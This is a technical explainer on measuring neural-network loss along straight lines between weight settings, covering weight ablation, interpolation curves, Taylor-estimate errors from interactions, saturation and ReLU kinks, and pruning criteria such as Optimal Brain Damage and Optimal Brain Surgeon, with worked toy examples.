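# Measuring Loss Along Straight Lines Between Weight Settings

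## The line between two weight settings and the loss along it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word. The function contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs are good. A weight setting assigns a value to every weight. It can be written as a vector, θ, with one entry per weight, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. This space has many dimensions even for small networks. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), studies a four-layer language model with 67 million weights.

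The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does at a given weight setting. To compute it, one runs the network on N examples, scores each output against the right answer and takes the average:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), tᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for example xᵢ, tᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the mismatch between them. For language models the penalty is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or word fragment) that came next, so lower values mean better predictions.

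Researchers often study what part of a network's weights does by removing it and measuring how much the loss rises, which is called weight ablation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated one weight at a time. They ran a language model twice on the same text, once as trained and once with a single weight set to zero, and took the difference in cross-entropy. Across four models, the differences ranged from above 10⁻³ to below 10⁻⁶, where they can't be distinguished from measurement noise. Researchers can also ablate a whole layer or a weight component, which is one of several vectors that add up to the network's weights. Some reset the ablated part to its value from before training instead of setting it to zero.

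Weight ablation is easy to confuse with activation patching, in which the experimenter overwrites an intermediate signal during a single run of the network. Khemais (2026) points out in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that patching alters one computation, whereas a weight edit alters the parameters behind every computation. Khemais also proves, for an idealized network that sums the contributions of its parts, that the size of either effect does not bound the size of the other. Results from patching therefore need further argument before they can be applied to weights.

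### The interpolation line

An ablation is a jump from one weight setting to another, and an experimenter can also run the network at the points in between. Call the two settings θ_A and θ_B. The interpolation line between them is the set of points

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, for α from 0 to 1.

At α = 0 the network has the weights θ_A, at α = 1 it has θ_B, and at α = 0.3 every weight is 70% of its value in θ_A plus 30% of its value in θ_B. If δ = θ_B − θ_A is the displacement, the line is θ(α) = θ_A + αδ. The loss curve L(α) is the loss at θ(α). If the intact network is at α = 0 and the ablated one at α = 1, then L(1) − L(0) is the ablation effect.

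When the ablation sets a component to zero, δ is the negative of that component, so the network at α is the intact network with that component multiplied by 1 − α. Scaling a component down without removing it fully is called partial ablation.

The measurement comes from research on training. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, put the random initial weights at α = 0 and the trained weights at α = 1. In most of their networks, the loss fell smoothly along the line, with no large rise. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, found that on larger networks the loss stays high until close to the trained weights.

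### Computing a loss curve

The procedure involves no training and needs only the two saved weight settings and some data.

1. Choose the two settings, which must belong to networks of the same architecture, and decide which one goes at α = 0.
2. Choose the values of α and mix the weights at each, entry by entry. Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, used 50 uniform steps; *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) used 21 evenly spaced points.
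3. Load each mixture into the network and run it on the same data every time, so that any difference in loss comes from the weights.
4. Record the average loss at each α and plot it.

Step 3 can go wrong for networks with batch normalization, which rescales internal signals using running averages from training. Those averages do not fit the signals of a mixed network, so Lucas and colleagues recomputed them from scratch at every point.

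A loss curve plots the loss against α, whereas the more familiar training curve plots it against training time. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if a training curve bounces up and down, one cannot tell whether the loss itself is bumpy or noise is making the optimizer change direction rapidly. A loss curve avoids this ambiguity because only α varies.

The same paper contains a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two weights, computes y = w₁w₂x, and should output 1 when x is 1, so its squared-error loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². The intact network has w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a loss of zero. We consider three destinations from there: w₂ removed, both weights removed, and w₁ = w₂ = −1, which also has zero loss because the minus signs cancel.

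| α | Remove w₂ only | Remove both weights | Move to (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formulas behind the columns are α², (1 − (1 − α)²)² and (1 − (1 − 2α)²)².

### Which two settings

What a loss curve can show depends on the weight settings at its ends. With the intact network at α = 0 and the ablated one at α = 1, the curve shows whether the damage from gradually removing part of the weights comes at once, builds up evenly, or appears only when that part is nearly gone.

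Interpolating from the initial weights at α = 0 to the trained weights at α = 1 shows whether the loss ever rises along the straight line between them. Training doesn't follow this line. It takes a complicated, high-dimensional path across the same loss surface, and the line is a one-dimensional slice of that surface. An ablation that returns every weight to its initial value follows the same line in reverse. In the toy network, the curve for removing both weights, read from bottom to top, is therefore also the curve from an initial setting of zero to the trained weights, and the loss falls all the way.

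In the remaining case, both endpoints are trained networks, and the curve shows whether a straight path of low loss connects them. No such path connects (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because both networks are perfect but their average is useless. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) follows the usual method for reading such curves. It plots the cross-entropy on held-out text at each mixture, draws a straight chord between the two endpoint losses, and takes the largest distance between curve and chord as the barrier. The choice of which network to place at α = 0 is arbitrary, and conventions differ. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, for example, puts network A at α = 1.

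These cases use the same formula but concern different facts about a network, and a finding about one pair of endpoints is not evidence about another. Lucas and colleagues likewise distinguish their own subject, the steady decrease in loss along the line from initial to trained weights, from connectivity between trained solutions. As of 2021, they knew of no work that had explored a link between the two.

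Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, describe the line as a "crude yet simple" measure of the loss landscape. The line leaves out nearly all of the space, but its two endpoints determine it completely. A plot of the loss over a plane or a volume depends strongly on which directions someone picks.

### The endpoint and the interior

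One run at α = 0 and one at α = 1 give the exact ablation effect for the chosen data. Measuring the loss at values of α in between shows how it changes along the line.

The toy network shows how much the endpoint can leave out. Removing w₂ alone and removing both weights have the same ablation effect, 1. At half strength, however, the loss is 0.25 when only w₂ is reduced and 0.56 when both weights are, because the output depends on their product and halving both leaves only a quarter of it. The column for (−1, −1) is a more extreme case, since its endpoint difference is zero and an experimenter who looked only at the ends would conclude that nothing had happened.

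That possibility matters for claims that a network does not use some part of its weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) count a weight component as fully unimportant for an input only if the output stays the same however much of the component they remove. Removing it completely tests only one of those amounts. To meet their condition, the curve must stay flat along the whole interpolation line.

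A study of activations gives a reason to measure intermediate points that also applies to weights. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined parts of language models whose contribution changes when the experimenter disturbs another part upstream. Such a part might switch on once the disturbance passes a certain level, or it might respond in proportion throughout. A deletion tests only one strength of disturbance, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. Ahmad and colleagues therefore applied the disturbance at graded strengths. They found a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 directions they could test, and straight lines through three strengths predicted the response at two further strengths to within a median of 9% of each direction's range. A switch would have produced a flat stretch and then a rise. The straight lines themselves are a finding about activations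 within a limited range, and none of the columns in the table above is straight.

### What to plot

The vertical axis can also show a measure other than loss, such as accuracy, the share of examples the network gets right. Accuracy is easier to grasp, but it changes only when the network's top answer changes, so it can stay constant while the loss climbs. *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) recorded both loss and task performance at each point and found that their trends were generally highly correlated.

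"The loss" can mean more than one thing. *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks* (2019) plots a training loss that adds a penalty on squared weights to the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy dominated that sum, so the penalty barely changed the curves' shapes. On a line that takes a component's weights to zero, such a penalty is more likely to mislead, because it shrinks with the weights and offsets part of the rise in cross-entropy. It is better to plot the cross-entropy alone and to state whether the data come from the training set or from held-out examples.

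Another option is to measure the divergence between the outputs of the mixed network and those of the intact one. For language models the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. An ablation may improve some predictions and worsen others, and these changes can cancel out in the average loss, but both raise the divergence. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use the divergence at each position in the text to locate where a weight matters, and the cross-entropy difference to summarize how much it matters overall. Divergence from the intact network is at its minimum of zero at α = 0, so its curve must start flat if it is smooth there. A loss curve can start by rising or falling, and may fall if the removed part was making predictions worse on the data in question.

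### Readings at α = 0

Much work on ablation predicts the ablation effect using only derivatives at the intact weights. The gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. The slope of the loss curve at α = 0 is gᵀδ, the sum of each derivative times the change in its weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of weights. The directional curvature δᵀHδ is the second derivative of the loss curve at the same point. As Grosse explains in *Taylor Approximations*, the loss curves upward along that direction where this value is positive and downward where it is negative. For a network with 67 million weights, H would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, but software can compute the product Hδ without building the matrix.

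A Taylor estimate extends these readings to the far end of the line:

first order: L(1) − L(0) ≈ gᵀδ

second order: L(1) − L(0) ≈ gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

Both formulas take their derivatives at θ_A and use no loss from elsewhere on the line. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) explains why researchers accept this limitation. Finding the best set of weights to delete would require running the network with each candidate set deleted, which takes too much computation. Derivatives take much less. If the ablation sets only weight k to zero, the first-order estimate is −gₖθₖ, so one gradient gives an estimate for every individual weight. However, both estimates are accurate only close to the intact weights, so they are unreliable when the ablation sets a large component to zero.

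In the toy network, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so the first-order estimate is zero for every ablation. All four entries of H equal 2, so the directional curvature is 2 for removing w₂ alone and 8 for removing both weights. The second-order estimates are therefore 1 and 4. The estimate for removing w₂ alone is exactly right, but the estimate for removing both weights is four times the measured effect. This is because the loss curve for removing both weights rises steeply at first and then flattens, and the slope and curvature at α = 0 don't reflect the flattening.

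## What a Taylor estimate leaves out and how the loss curve shows it

The second-order Taylor estimate replaces the loss curve with a parabola:

P(α) = L(0) + αL′(0) + ½α²L″(0)

Here L′(0) is the slope gᵀδ and L″(0) is the directional curvature δᵀHδ, both at the intact weights. The parabola has the same height, slope and curvature as the loss curve at α = 0, and its rise from α = 0 to α = 1 estimates the ablation effect. The estimate is exact if the loss curve's curvature stays constant along the whole line. Otherwise the curve and the parabola separate, and calculus gives the exact size of the gap.

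### The error as an integral

At each point on the line the slope of the loss curve is L′(α) = ∇L(θ(α))ᵀδ, the product of the gradient at that point and the displacement. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the slopes add up to the ablation effect:

L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(α) dα

The first-order estimate uses L′(0) in place of L′(α) everywhere. Integration by parts gives the part it omits:

L(1) − L(0) = L′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − α)L″(α) dα

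The factor 1 − α appears because curvature at a point alters the slope for the rest of the line. Curvature near the intact weights therefore counts for more than the same curvature near the ablated ones. In *A Step Towards Forgetting*, Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026) use this formula to study how fine-tuning damages what a language model learned earlier. They place the weights before one training update at α = 0 and the weights after it at α = 1. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) applies the formula to each update of a training run and adds up the results. The overall distance the weights moved is not enough to determine this total.

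A second integration by parts separates out the curvature at α = 0:

L(1) − L(0) = L′(0) + ½L″(0) + ½∫₀¹ (1 − α)²L‴(α) dα

The last term is the error of the second-order estimate. The estimate is too low if L‴ is positive along the whole line, because the curvature keeps growing, and too high if L‴ is negative throughout.

A bound on the error needs only a limit on how quickly the curvature changes. Suppose that L″ is ρ-Lipschitz in α, which means that its values at any two points differ by at most ρ times the distance between them. The error of the second-order estimate also equals

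∫₀¹ (1 − α)(L″(α) − L″(0)) dα

and the second bracket is never larger than ρα in size. The error is therefore at most ρ∫₀¹ (1 − α)α dα = ρ/6. The same argument, stopped at an earlier point, shows that curve and parabola differ by at most ρα³/6 at α.

Work on optimization usually states this bound for the whole weight space. *Stochastic Variance-Reduced Cubic Regularization for Nonconvex Optimization* (2018) uses Nesterov and Polyak's result that the error is at most M‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the displacement and M limits how quickly the Hessian changes in any direction. Under that condition, ρ is at most M‖δ‖³, so the bound along the line is at least as tight. Doubling the displacement multiplies the M‖δ‖³/6 bound by eight, which is why Taylor estimates are risky for large ablations.

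In a deep network, a value of M or ρ derived from the architecture can be too large to be useful. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, proves the ρ/6 bound for a related operation, replacing the output of one unit with a constant, and derives ρ from the sizes of the later weight matrices. This ρ contains the cube of the product of those sizes, so it can grow exponentially with the number of layers between the unit and the output. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound. Finding the true ρ for a line requires measuring curvature all along it, which takes more work than running the ablated network once.

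### Averaging the gradient along the line

The ablation effect is the integral of the slope from α = 0 to α = 1, so it equals ḡᵀδ exactly, where ḡ is the average gradient over that range. The first-order estimate has the same form but uses the gradient at the intact weights instead of the average.

Several methods score weights this way. *SInGE* (2022) adds up gradients while weights shrink towards zero, on the grounds that setting them to zero abruptly takes the network outside the region where the first gradient is informative. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) integrates gradients in the opposite direction, from zero at α = 0 to the trained values at α = 1, partly because gradients at the trained weights alone can be misleadingly small. To save computation, it samples one random point on the line for each batch of data.

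*Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) notes that subtracting the losses at the two ends gives the same total as integrating the gradient, with less computation. The paper uses the integral because it also gives each weight's contribution. Weight k contributes δₖḡₖ, its change times its average gradient along the line, and these contributions add up to L(1) − L(0). In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) divide the loss change of each training step in this way. They average gradients with Simpson's rule, which counts the midpoint four times as much as each end, and add points until the contributions sum to within 0.001 of the measured change.

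Lan and colleagues point out that every path between the same two weight settings gives the same total change in loss, but each weight's share of that change depends on the path. An example is the earlier two-weight network y = w₁w₂x, with its loss now halved to ½(1 − w₁w₂)². Removing both weights raises the loss by 0.5. On the straight line the two weights move together, and each gets a share of 0.25. If w₂ goes to zero first and w₁ follows, w₂ gets 0.5 and w₁ gets nothing, because the output is already zero when w₁ starts to move. Removing either weight alone also raises the loss by 0.5, twice its share on the straight line. A weight's share is therefore its part of the effect of one particular ablation, and it does not predict the effect of removing that weight alone.

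### Interaction between weights

The same two-weight network shows the first way in which a parabola can go wrong. With (1, 1) at α = 0 and (0, 0) at α = 1, both weights equal 1 − α and the loss curve is

L(α) = ½(1 − (1 − α)²)² = 2α² − 2α³ + ½α⁴

| α | Loss, both weights removed | Parabola 2α² | With third-order term, 2α² − 2α³ | Loss and parabola, only w₂ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
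| 0.25 | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.439 | 1.125 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The true effect of removing both weights is 0.5, and the second-order estimate is 2. Adding the third-order term changes the estimate to 0, which would mean that deleting the whole network leaves the loss unchanged. The third derivative is −12(1 − α), so the error formula gives −6∫₀¹ (1 − α)³ dα = −1.5, which is the true effect minus the second-order estimate. The largest absolute value of L‴ is 12, so ρ/6 bounds the size of this error by 2.

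When only w₂ goes to zero, the loss is ½α² and the estimate is again exact. With w₁ fixed, the output is proportional to w₂, so the squared error is quadratic in w₂. The estimate is also exact for any group of weights on which the output depends linearly, provided the loss is squared error.

The second-order estimate is wrong for removing both weights because it gets their interaction wrong. Removing either weight alone raises the loss by 0.5, so removing both would raise it by 1 if they acted independently. The actual increase is 0.5, because once one weight is zero the other has no effect on the output. The interaction therefore lowers the ablation effect by 0.5, but in the second-order estimate it raises the effect by 1. All four entries of the Hessian equal 1 at (1, 1). The diagonal entries contribute 1 to the estimate, and the off-diagonal entries, which describe the interaction, contribute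 another 1.

The sign is wrong because the interaction reverses along the line. Near the intact weights, shrinking both weights reduces the product about twice as fast as shrinking one, so the squared error grows about four times as fast. Further along, less and less of the product remains to be removed. The off-diagonal entry, 2w₁w₂ − 1, falls from 1 at the intact weights to −1 at the ablated ones, crossing zero at α ≈ 0.29.

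Estimates that leave out interactions between weights avoid this error but miss the effect of those interactions on the loss. A first-order estimate for a group of weights, for example, is the sum of the estimates for its members. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use first-order scores to choose 1,000 weights from the billions in a language model, then set those weights to zero and measure the effects, so the error affects only which weights they choose. Another common shortcut keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian, as Laurent and colleagues describe for the pruning method Optimal Brain Damage. In the two-weight network, the diagonal gives an estimate of 1, which is closer to 0.5 than the full estimate is, because omitting the interaction causes a smaller error here than including it with the wrong sign.

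Interactions are not peculiar to toy networks. In a small image classifier, Asiaee computed the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs of 32 units at a time. The off-diagonal part had on average 0.849 of the size of the whole matrix, as measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. Those numbers concern unit outputs, and the corresponding ratio for weights may differ. Ruscio and colleagues measured an interaction between two parts of a weight displacement, one made of accumulated older gradients and the other of the current gradient. In one training update, curvature along the older part added 0.082 to the loss and curvature along the current part added 0.013, while the interaction between them subtracted 0.054. (These losses are in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms.)

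### Saturated output probabilities

A parabola can also fail when the ablation removes only one weight. Consider a model that chooses between two answers, and let the margin m be the logarithm of the odds it gives to the correct one. The cross-entropy is then log(1 + e^(−m)), known as the logistic loss. Suppose that a single weight of 6 supplies the whole margin. Taking it to zero gives m = 6(1 − α) and

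L(α) = log(1 + e^(−6(1 − α)))

At α = 0 the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9975 and the loss is 0.002. At α = 1 the probability is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, so the ablation effect is about 0.69.

The derivatives at the intact weight are tiny by comparison, with a slope of 0.015 and a curvature of 0.089, which give a second-order estimate of 0.059. This estimate makes the weight look almost unimportant, even though the weight is responsible for everything the model gets right.

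The cause is saturation. When the probability of the correct answer is nearly 1, a slightly smaller margin barely changes it, so the loss is almost flat. The loss rises quickly only after much of the margin is gone. At α = 1 the curvature is 9, about a hundred times its initial value. Adding Taylor terms improves the estimate slowly, to 0.15 at third order and 0.28 at fourth order. With ρ about 20.8, the error bound ρ/6 is about 3.5, much larger than the actual error of 0.63.

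Averaging gradients along the line works well in this case. The slopes at α = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.015, 0.285 and 3. Simpson's rule combines them into an estimate of 0.692, and the true effect is 0.691. Most of that estimate comes from the ablated end, where the slope is 200 times its initial value. Saturation is one of the reasons *IGU-LoRA* gives for integrating.

Saturation can also make an estimate too high. Suppose the intact model has a margin of m = 0, and ablating a harmful weight raises the margin to 6. The loss then falls by 0.69. Its slope at the start is −3 and its curvature is 9, so the second-order estimate is −3 + 4.5 = 1.5, which wrongly predicts that the ablation increases the loss.

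### A direction with no initial curvature

In the third example, the slope and the curvature are both zero at α = 0. The network is again y = w₁w₂x, but the correct output is 0, so the loss for x = 1 is ½(w₁w₂)². Gradient descent from (1, 1) shrinks both weights together towards (0, 0). An experimenter then ablates the trained network by resetting both weights to their initial values. Along the line from the trained setting (0, 0) at α = 0 to the reset setting (1, 1) at α = 1, the loss is ½α⁴.

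The true effect is 0.5, but the first-, second- and third-order estimates are all zero. At (0, 0), the gradient is zero, and so is the Hessian, whose entries are w₂², w₁² and 2w₁w₂. The third derivative along the line is also zero there.

If the experimenter resets only w₁, the product stays at zero and the loss does not change. The second-order estimate is also zero for this reset, and this time it is correct. Zero curvature at the start can therefore occur whether the loss stays flat along the whole line or eventually rises. Measuring the loss along the line distinguishes the two cases.

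Exactly zero curvature in every direction is exceptional. Here it occurs at the origin, where the two axes, which contain all the settings with zero loss, cross. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) contains a two-layer linear network with such a point at (0, 0), and proves that standard training of a smooth network almost never arrives at one. But the estimate can also be far too low near such a point. From (0.1, 0), an ordinary point on one axis, the curvature towards (1, 1) is 0.01, so the estimate is 0.005, a hundredth of the true effect.

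### Kinks from ReLU units

All of these curves are smooth, but many networks contain ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The loss of such a network can have a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) describes the loss surface for networks whose loss function is also made of straight pieces. The weight space divides into regions, and inside each one the loss is linear in each weight while the others stay fixed. Any curvature inside a region therefore comes from interactions between weights. The loss has no well-defined gradient along the boundaries between regions.

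A Taylor estimate of any order can miss the effect of removing a weight, even with only one unit. Let the output be max(0, wx + b) with w = −2, b = 1 and x = 1, let the correct output be 0, and let the loss be half the squared error. The weight's only function is to keep the unit off. When it is intact, the unit's input is −1 and the loss is zero. Small changes to w leave the unit off, so every derivative of the loss is zero at the intact weights, and a Taylor estimate there predicts no change in loss. Taking w to zero along w = −2(1 − α) changes the unit's input to 2α − 1, which becomes positive after α = 0.5. From there the loss is ½(2α − 1)², and it reaches 0.5 at α = 1.

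The ρ/6 bound does not apply here because the curvature jumps from 0 to 4 at α = 0.5, and no finite ρ allows a jump. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) proves that even the gradient has no global limit on how quickly it changes, for a single ReLU unit and a single data point. Asiaee therefore restricts the bound for ReLU networks to replacements that stay inside one region, and notes that crossing a boundary adds an error that the bound does not include.

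The identity L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(α) dα holds even where the loss curve has kinks, because the loss itself has no jumps. The formula with L″ needs an extra term if the slope jumps. A jump of size J at α = c adds J(1 − c) to the ablation effect, because the change in slope applies over the remaining distance, 1 − c. In the example above the slope is continuous, but if the correct output were 1, the slope would jump from 0 to −2 as the unit switched on, and the extra term would be −1.

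On a real dataset the unit switches at a different α for each example, so the average loss has many small kinks that may look like smooth curvature. The Hessian that software computes from the intact weights does not include this curvature. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) calculates the omission for one ReLU. If an ablation shifts the unit's input by d, and p is the density of examples at zero input, the average output differs from its linear prediction by about ½d²p. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, p is ½, and for a shift of 0.2 the omission is 0.01, compared with a predicted change of 0.1. The omission shrinks with the square of the shift, whereas the error of a second-order estimate on a smooth loss shrinks with the cube, so making the ablation smaller improves the estimate less when the loss has kinks.

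### Reading the cause from the gap

Plotting the measured curve L(α) and its Taylor estimate P(α) on the same axes shows the gap between them, L(α) − P(α). The table gives L(α) and P(α) for the saturated model, the flat direction and the ReLU unit.

| α | Saturation: loss | Saturation: parabola | Flat direction: loss | ReLU unit: loss | Parabola for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
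| 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.201 | 0.039 | 0.158 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.062 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Where the gap between the parabola and the loss curve opens helps show what causes it. With two interacting weights, it opens early, and the parabola is already 30% above the curve at α = 0.25. With saturation, most of the gap appears in the last quarter of the line. On a smooth curve, the gap near α = 0 is approximately L‴(0)α³/6, so if the third derivative at the start explains the whole gap, the gap divided by α³ stays roughly constant. In the interaction example, this ratio stays between −2 and −1.5. With saturation, it increases from 0.09 to 0.63, which means that the relevant change in curvature happens far from the intact weights.

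A gap that grows with α² from the start suggests kinks or a wrong value for the initial curvature. Wrong curvature values are common because pruning methods often replace the Hessian with an approximation that is easier to compute. Laurent and colleagues, for example, use the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix in their second-order estimates.

The shape alone rarely settles the cause. Interaction put the curve below the parabola, but so did saturation when the ablation helped the undecided model. A few additional measurements can separate the explanations:

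- For interaction, ablate the parts one at a time as well as together. If each separate curve follows its own parabola and the joint curve does not, the error comes from the way the parts combine.
- For saturation, plot the margin on the correct answer against α next to the loss. If the margin follows a straight line and the loss bends, the bend comes from turning margins into probabilities.
- For a flat direction, check whether the slope and curvature at α = 0 are both close to zero while the loss rises further along. On logarithmic axes, the curve ½α⁴ becomes a straight line with slope 4.
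- For kinks, count how many ReLU units switch on or off along the line, and on which examples.

A Taylor estimate of an ablation's effect may be wrong for more than one reason. Removing a component from a language model can change many interacting weights, switch units on or off, and lower the probability of an answer that was nearly certain. The total error then cannot be divided uniquely among these causes, but the plots can still show which of them matter.

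### How far the parabola holds

Comparing the estimate with the measured effect at α = 1 gives the error of one prediction. Reporting how much of the line the parabola describes is more informative. For a chosen tolerance ε, this is the largest α such that the gap stays within ε at every point from 0 to α. Every point must be checked because the curve can leave the parabola and return. For example, if the gap were α³(1 − α), the estimate of the ablation effect would be exactly right even though the curve departs from the parabola everywhere between 0 and 1.

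The tolerance can be a fixed share of the full ablation effect, or a share of the rise in loss up to the same point. The choice matters a good deal:

| Example | Gap within 10% of the full effect | Gap within 10% of the rise so far |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights removed | up to α = 0.30 | up to α = 0.09 |
| Saturated probability | up to α = 0.62 | up to α = 0.15 |
| Flat direction | up to α = 0.56 | nowhere beyond α = 0 |
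| ReLU unit | up to α = 0.66 | up to α = 0.50 |

The first column helps an experimenter check whether the parabola would mislead them about the overall size of the damage. Its range is wide for a saturated model because hardly any of the damage has happened by the end of that range. The second column is stricter and suits work on small partial ablations, where the loss rises only slightly.

When the loss is measured at only a few points, the limit of the range where the parabola is accurate can only be located between two of them. At steps of 0.25, the curve for removing both weights is within 0.05 of its parabola at α = 0.25 but not at α = 0.5, so the limit lies between those values. A complete statement of the range therefore includes the tolerance, the last point inside it, the first point outside it, and which weight setting is at α = 0. Noise in the measured losses can also make the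 limit harder to locate.

If ρ is known, we can find a safe range for α without measuring any losses. The gap is at most ρα³/6, so it stays within ε at least up to α = (6ε/ρ)^(1/3). For the two interacting weights, this formula gives 0.29, close to the true limit of 0.30. For the saturated model, it gives 0.27, well below the true limit of 0.62, because ρ reflects the rapid change in curvature near the ablated end.

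Ruscio and colleagues instead compare the first-order estimate at α = 1 with its error. They put each loss increase above 0.05 nats in the first of these categories that fits. It is a reversal if the estimate predicted a fall of more than 0.01 nats, amplified if the error adds more than 0.01 nats and at least a quarter of the increase, and "first-order dominated" if the estimate is positive and at least as large as the error. In a sample of updates to two small language models, Pythia and SmolLM2, 19 such increases passed their numerical checks, of which 17 were first-order dominated and two were amplified. A separate experiment with another model, OLMo, produced a reversal in which the slope at α = 0 predicted a fall of 0.13 nats but the loss rose by 0.29. These displacements are single training updates, so the estimate's success in most of them is no evidence that it works for ablations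 that remove a whole component. Nine of the 96 lines in the sample also failed the numerical checks, so it is somewhat uncertain how often curvature matters even for updates.

When the range falls short of α = 1, an experimenter can still use Taylor estimates by dividing the line into shorter steps and recomputing the derivatives at the start of each. With n equal steps, the error in each is at most ρ/(6n³), so the total error is at most ρ/(6n²). For the two interacting weights, the estimate is 2 with one step, 0.81 with two and 0.57 with four, and the true value is 0.5. Laurent and colleagues recommend the same approach for pruning, where recomputing the derivatives can also change which weights are selected for removal.

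## Taylor estimates against measured loss when weights are removed

Researchers first used Taylor estimates for pruning, which means removing weights to shrink a network and reduce the computation it needs. Most of the evidence on how well the estimates work therefore comes from pruning experiments. These experiments rarely compare the predicted rise in loss with the measured rise. Instead, researchers use the estimates to choose which weights to delete and then test the remaining network, often by its accuracy after retraining. Laurent and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper that had reported the change in loss that pruning criteria are designed to minimize.

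### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

LeCun, Denker and Solla published Optimal Brain Damage in 1989. The method starts from the second-order estimate gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ and simplifies it. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the gradient g is zero, so the first term disappears. It also ignores interactions between weights, which leaves only the diagonal of H. Setting weight k to zero means δₖ = −θₖ, so the predicted rise in loss, called the weight's saliency, is

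sₖ = ½Hₖₖθₖ²

The method deletes the weights with the lowest saliencies. Like any Taylor estimate, it also assumes that the step is small.

In practice the method uses the diagonal of the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the part of H that comes from curvature in the network's outputs. Laurent and colleagues point out that, for networks that output probabilities, the saliency computed with this matrix and no gradient term estimates the KL divergence between the intact and pruned networks' outputs instead of the change in loss. This estimate can't be negative, so it can't identify a weight whose removal would lower the loss.

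Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork published in 1992, deletes a weight and adjusts the others to compensate. It looks for the displacement δ with the smallest ½δᵀHδ among those that take weight k to zero. Van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, give the general solution, which for a single weight becomes

sₖ = θₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ)

δ = −(θₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ

where eₖ is a vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The inverse matrix brings in the interactions that Optimal Brain Damage leaves out. The method still assumes a zero gradient and a small step. Because the other weights move too, the pruned network is at a different weight setting from the one that plain deletion would reach, and the interpolation line to it changes every weight.

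The compensation can fail badly when the step is large. In the earlier two-weight network with loss ½(1 − w₁w₂)², all four entries of H are equal at (1, 1), so in the quadratic approximation lowering w₂ doesn't change the loss if w₁ rises by the same amount. (This H has no inverse, but adding a small number to its diagonal gives it one and barely changes the result.) Optimal Brain Surgeon would delete w₂, raise w₁ to about 2 and predict a loss near zero. The actual output is 2 × 0 = 0, and the loss is 0.5. The compensation works well for a small step. With w₂ at 0.9 and w₁ at 1.1, the loss is 0.00005, a hundredth of what it would be if w₁ stayed at 1.

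### One large removal or many small ones

Laurent and colleagues tested how much the small-step assumption matters. They trained three image classifiers, each with five random seeds: a fully connected network with 260,000 weights on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and two convolutional networks, VGG11 (9.7 million weights) and PreActResNet18, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then removed 98.85% of the weights from the MNIST network and 95.6% from the other two, choosing the weights with the lowest scores on one of four criteria:

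- **Magnitude:** θₖ², which uses no derivatives.
- **Optimal Brain Damage:** ½Gₖₖθₖ², where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix.
- **Linear:** |gₖθₖ|, the size of the first-order estimate.
- **Quadratic:** |−gₖθₖ + ½Gₖₖθₖ²|, which keeps the gradient term that Optimal Brain Damage drops.

Taking absolute values makes a predicted fall in loss count against removal as much as a predicted rise, because the aim was to leave the loss unchanged.

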